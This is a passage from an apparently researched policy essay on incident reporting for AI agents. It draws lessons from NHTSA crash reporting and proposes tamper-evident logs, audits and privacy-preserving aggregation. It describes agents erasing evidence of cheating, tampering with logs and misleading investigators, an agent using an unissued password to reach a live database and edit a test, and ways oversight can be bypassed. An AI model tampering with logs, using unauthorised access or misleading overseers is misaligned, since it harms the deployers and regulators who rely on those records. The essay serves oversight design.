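|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

San Francisco had the most crashes and Austin the fewest, but Austin had the highest estimated rate. That ranking is uncertain because the paper divided Waymo's recent miles among the cities according to each city's share of Waymo's total miles through the end of 2025. If Waymo had recently grown faster in Austin than elsewhere, Austin's true mileage would be higher than estimated and its crash rate lower.

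Trends have the same problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while mileage rose about 3.3-fold. Part of the 2025 mileage is extrapolated. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025, which may explain part of the fall.

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction. A regulator can use a crash count to spot a problem, but the count depends on how much and where a system drives as well as how well it drives.

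### The crashes Ford didn't know about

Uneven reporting is harder to correct than missing mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the owner reports it.

Ford learned from outside sources about two fatal crashes in 2024 involving its cars while they were using the company's hands-free driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, found that Ford learned of one crash a month later, from the board's investigators. That car had placed an automatic emergency call about two seconds after the impact. Ford learned of the other crash after two weeks, from a social media post (Consumer Reports, 2026). That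 car had been sending Ford data until six seconds before it hit a stationary vehicle, but Ford collected the data to evaluate its system and didn't include signals such as airbag deployment.

Ford filed 35 reports on driver assistance between July 2021 and December 2025, or about eight a year. At least 16 of them came from drivers or their representatives. NHTSA expects companies that report on such systems to average 86 reports a year each. A few companies send far more reports than the rest, so that average is a poor benchmark for Ford. But NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) also found disparities between manufacturers and concluded that the database probably misses crashes.

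NHTSA has amended the order three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The latest amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, because the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends even though NHTSA often took days to follow up. It also removed duplicate reports and set a $1,000 damage threshold for some minor crashes. Together with better estimates of the work involved, these changes cut the expected burden from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

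In May 2026, NHTSA declined requests to add mileage, near misses and independent verification to its order, largely because of the extra work. It plans to turn the order into permanent regulations. For AI agents, much of that work could be automated. Software that counts incidents can also count sessions, so a regulator should ask for both from the start.

### When honest companies look worse

Suppose company A has 100 incidents a year and finds 90 of them, while company B, which uses agents just as much, has 300 and finds 60. B would look safer in a published ranking based on incidents found. It could improve its position further by making its detector less sensitive or grading incidents as less severe. It could also halve its rate per session, without preventing any incidents, by adding one trivial session for every real one.

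An auditor can catch some of this by rechecking a random sample, starting with the alarms a company dismissed. Suppose the bank marked 500 alarms as false, but 10% of them were real incidents. An auditor who read 60 at random would have about a 0.2% chance of missing every real incident (0.9^60).

Incidents that raised no alarm are much harder to find. Suppose a company reports one incident per 100,000 sessions when the true rate is ten times as high. A random sample of 30,000 sessions would contain three incidents on average. Finding three or more would be strong evidence of under-reporting, because fewer than 1 in 250 audits would find that many if the reported rate were correct. But the auditor would find three or more only 58% of the time, even with software that recognised every incident.

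Remote attestation could show that the bank was running the agreed detector, but not that the bank had fed every session into it. So the auditor would also need to compare the bank's session count with the vendor's usage records.

Companies also need a reason to report incidents. In 2024, the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million after its crash reports omitted that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. But a penalty for concealing an incident doesn't help if the company never learned of it. Consumer Reports objects that the duty to report begins only when a manufacturer receives "notice" of a crash, which rewards manufacturers for collecting less data. It wants the duty to cover any manufacturer with the technical ability to monitor its cars. NHTSA replied that notice already includes information from any source. This only partly answers the objection, because a broad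 definition doesn't make anyone collect data. A rule for AI agents would have to require companies to run the detector.

The regulator should also require reports of zero incidents. NHTSA used to make companies confirm each month that they had nothing to report, but dropped this in 2025 to save work. An agent's software could send a zero automatically, and secure aggregation would still let the regulator see which companies had stopped reporting.

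A regulator can impose strict reporting duties and still treat those who report leniently. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EU aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment and the removal of names. A regulator of AI agents could likewise penalize companies lightly for incidents they disclose and heavily for incidents they conceal. It could also publish only industry totals, which would remove companies' incentive to improve their ranking but leave customers with no way to compare products.

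### Altered logs and false reports

The agent itself might falsify the data. Hou and colleagues' prototype reads session files that coding agents save on the developer's machine, and an agent with a shell and the developer's permissions could usually edit those files. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate logs, and that an attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack that never appears in a report. Agents may also tamper with logs without an attacker. OpenAI's agents, for example, tried to erase evidence of cheating. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, can give them an incentive to mislead investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this.

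One defence is a tamper-evident log, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one. Suppose the bank's agent logs in to the live database, queries it and edits the test. If the agent later deletes the login entry, the query entry will still contain the login's hash, and the mismatch will reveal the deletion. But an agent that could rewrite the whole log could recalculate every hash. To guard against this, the bank's software could send the latest hash every few minutes to an outside organisation, where the agent couldn't change it. Adding a secret random string to each entry would stop that organisation from guessing the contents.

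This protects only events that someone recorded. The bank therefore also needs records from systems that the agent can't control, such as the database server's list of logins. If a login on that list is missing from the agent's log, the bank knows the log is incomplete.

A gateway between the agent and the model can keep another independent record, but some traffic may bypass it. In the trial by Hou and colleagues, the gateway captured only 91 of 6,775 requests. The other 98.7% bypassed it because they came from agents signed in through subscriptions. The trial was small and may not be typical, but it shows that a company with a gateway could still miss nearly all of its agents' requests.

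False reports from outsiders can distort the totals too. If each company may report up to five incidents a week, a rival with 20 shell companies could add 100 false incidents a week. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Secure aggregation makes the attack harder to detect because nobody can read the individual reports. The operator would have to vet participants beforehand, perhaps using vendors' customer records.

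### Agents that no vendor can see

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no vendor receives the requests or the alerts. Some agents run this way could be among the most dangerous. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers of a worm, a program that copies itself between devices. It ran on publicly available models hosted locally and changed its approach as it spread.

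The best response is to require deployers as well as vendors to report. A bank would then have to report on all its agents, whichever models they used, and could run the same counting software for each. Developers of open-source agent software could build the reporting in, though anyone could remove it. The requirement would bring in law-abiding companies that host their own models, but not criminals.

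A regulator could use victims' reports to estimate how many attacks on outsiders the telemetry misses. Suppose victims report 50 break-ins by agents, and the telemetry contains matching records for 20 of them. The telemetry seems to cover about 40% of such break-ins, so if it contains records of 80 in total, the true number is probably around 200. This assumes that victims are equally likely to report attacks by monitored and unmonitored agents, and that someone can match the reports to the records. Matching would often be difficult. Hugging Face, for example, initially had no idea whose agents had attacked it. The method also can't measure incidents like the bank's, which no outsider sees.

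### Attackers, employers and rivals

A central store of traces from a thousand companies would be a valuable target for attackers. The operator can instead leave the traces with the companies and collect only totals and encrypted fingerprints. An attacker would then have to break into each company separately, though small companies might protect their traces less well than a specialist operator would.

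Employers could misuse the data even without a security breach. Hou and colleagues imagine a senior engineer who gets an accepted fix from an agent after two or three requests, while a junior colleague needs nine. They want to use such differences for coaching, but a manager could use them to decide whom to dismiss. They recommend keeping coaching data separate from management reports and limiting how long companies keep raw transcripts. For safety telemetry, counting incidents by company instead of by team would help. Employees would also need protection from being disciplined for an agent's unexpected behaviour, or they might stop reporting it.

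Withholding details to protect companies from their rivals can make public data less useful. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for three fields in crash reports: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the description of the crash. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential, because researchers use the descriptions to understand what happened. An agent's trace contains far more private information than a crash description, so publishing traces in full isn't realistic, but someone independent could read them on the public's behalf.

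### What each method can answer

| Method | What it reveals | What it hides | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-style reporting | How many failures share a fingerprint | Prompts and code, unless the company agrees to send them | Why the agent failed |
| Differential privacy | Trends in common types of event | How much any one company contributed | Whether a single catastrophe occurred |
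| Model-written summaries | Faults that nobody had thought to count | Individual records, if the safeguards work | Exact rates, or how often rare faults occur |
| Vendor alerts | Suspicious activity at one customer | Most content from the vendor's staff | How common a fault is across the industry |
| Aviation-style reports | What happened, according to the people involved | Who reported it | How common a problem is, or what nobody noticed |

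A regulator would need to combine several of these methods, because the ones that produce reliable totals can't explain them.

### A two-level design

NHTSA already collects data in two stages. A brief report helps it decide which crashes to investigate, and it can then ask for details such as mileage. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly suggest varying a report's detail depending on whether it is for the public, for reproducing an incident or for a court. For agents, the first stage could consist of privacy-preserving totals, and the second would give an investigator access to traces that deployers had kept.

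Suppose a thousand companies take part, and a new version of a coding agent starts using stray passwords more often:

1. The bank's software flags the login to the live database because the bank never issued that password to the agent. It adds one to the week's count and saves the trace in a tamper-evident log on the bank's servers.
2. All thousand companies submit their counts through secure aggregation. The weekly total for this type of event is normally about 200, but it rises to 330 and stays there the next week.
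3. The bank also submits an encrypted fingerprint. Once ten companies have sent the same one, the operator can read it. Fourteen companies eventually do, all using the new version.
4. The rise and the shared fingerprint together meet a trigger that the regulator published in advance. The operator announces the fingerprint, and each company's software checks for matches and stops deleting the relevant traces. Companies with a match must tell the investigator.
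5. The investigator picks five of the 14 at random and reads their traces on the companies' own machines, taking away findings but no copies.
6. The traces show that the new version treats any password it can read as one it may use. The vendor corrects this, the companies clear out their old files, and the regulator watches whether the weekly total falls.

The trigger should be set high enough that random variation rarely sets it off. With a cap of five reports per company and ε = 1 for each weekly total, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 7. A weekly count that averages 200 also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the combined standard deviation is about 16. A limit of 250 would be roughly three standard deviations above normal. If the regulator tracked 40 types of event and raised an alarm whenever a single week exceeded the limit, it could expect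 about three false alarms a year. Requiring two high weeks in a row would eliminate nearly all of these but delay real alarms by a week.

Privacy would be weaker than ε = 1 suggests, because each company would report on 40 types of event every week. The regulator could start with fewer types or publish some totals monthly.

Reading five traces would be enough to show whether a cause was widespread. If only half of the 14 companies had the problem in step 6, the chance of finding it in all five traces would be about 1%.

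A single catastrophe needs a different trigger, because the noise could hide it and no other company would have a matching fingerprint. The company would have to report serious harm by name, and that report alone would give the investigator access.

Flagged traces would also have to be kept for longer than the 30 days that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems use. In this example, the trigger might take three or four weeks to operate, or months if the fault spread slowly. Keeping a few flagged traces for a year would be much less intrusive than keeping every trace for a month.

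The first step is the weakest, because an incident that the bank's software fails to flag will not reach either level. Model-written summaries could help find such incidents. Nobody has tested the whole design, although companies already use versions of most of its parts.

### Who should run it

A vendor would have the easiest access because it already handles requests to its hosted models and knows how much customers use them. But it would be judging its own product, and it couldn't see its competitors' customers or self-hosted agents. Deployers that won't trust a vendor with their traces may not trust it to choose the trigger either.

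An industry body could combine data from several vendors and would understand the technology. But it would depend on its members for money and cooperation, and some vendors might not join. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, were absent from the alliance behind SAFE in August.

Companies would probably find a neutral nonprofit easier to trust. Internet Security Research Group already runs servers for secure aggregation, and MITRE handles competing airlines' data. But neither could force an AI company to take part, so a nonprofit would get only the data companies agreed to share.

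Legislators could give a government institute that power. The institute would be independent of the vendors but not necessarily of politicians, and companies might fear that their reports would reach the officials who decide on penalties.

These weaknesses are a good reason to divide the work. A nonprofit and an industry body could each run one of the two aggregation servers. A separate public investigator could have the legal right to open traces but no power to issue fines. This separation is useful because the investigator can also criticise the regulator. In its report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB criticised the regulator as well as the carmaker, blaming "inaction" by NHTSA and its parent department for inconsistent data. The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. NHTSA doesn't have to follow such advice,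 and two months later it decided to keep the reporting order in its current form.

An investigator of AI incidents would need new legislation to demand traces from any company. Until then, vendors could require customers to give investigators access to traces as a condition of using their models, much as vendors already set terms for storing and monitoring requests. Companies that host their own models would not be covered unless they volunteered.
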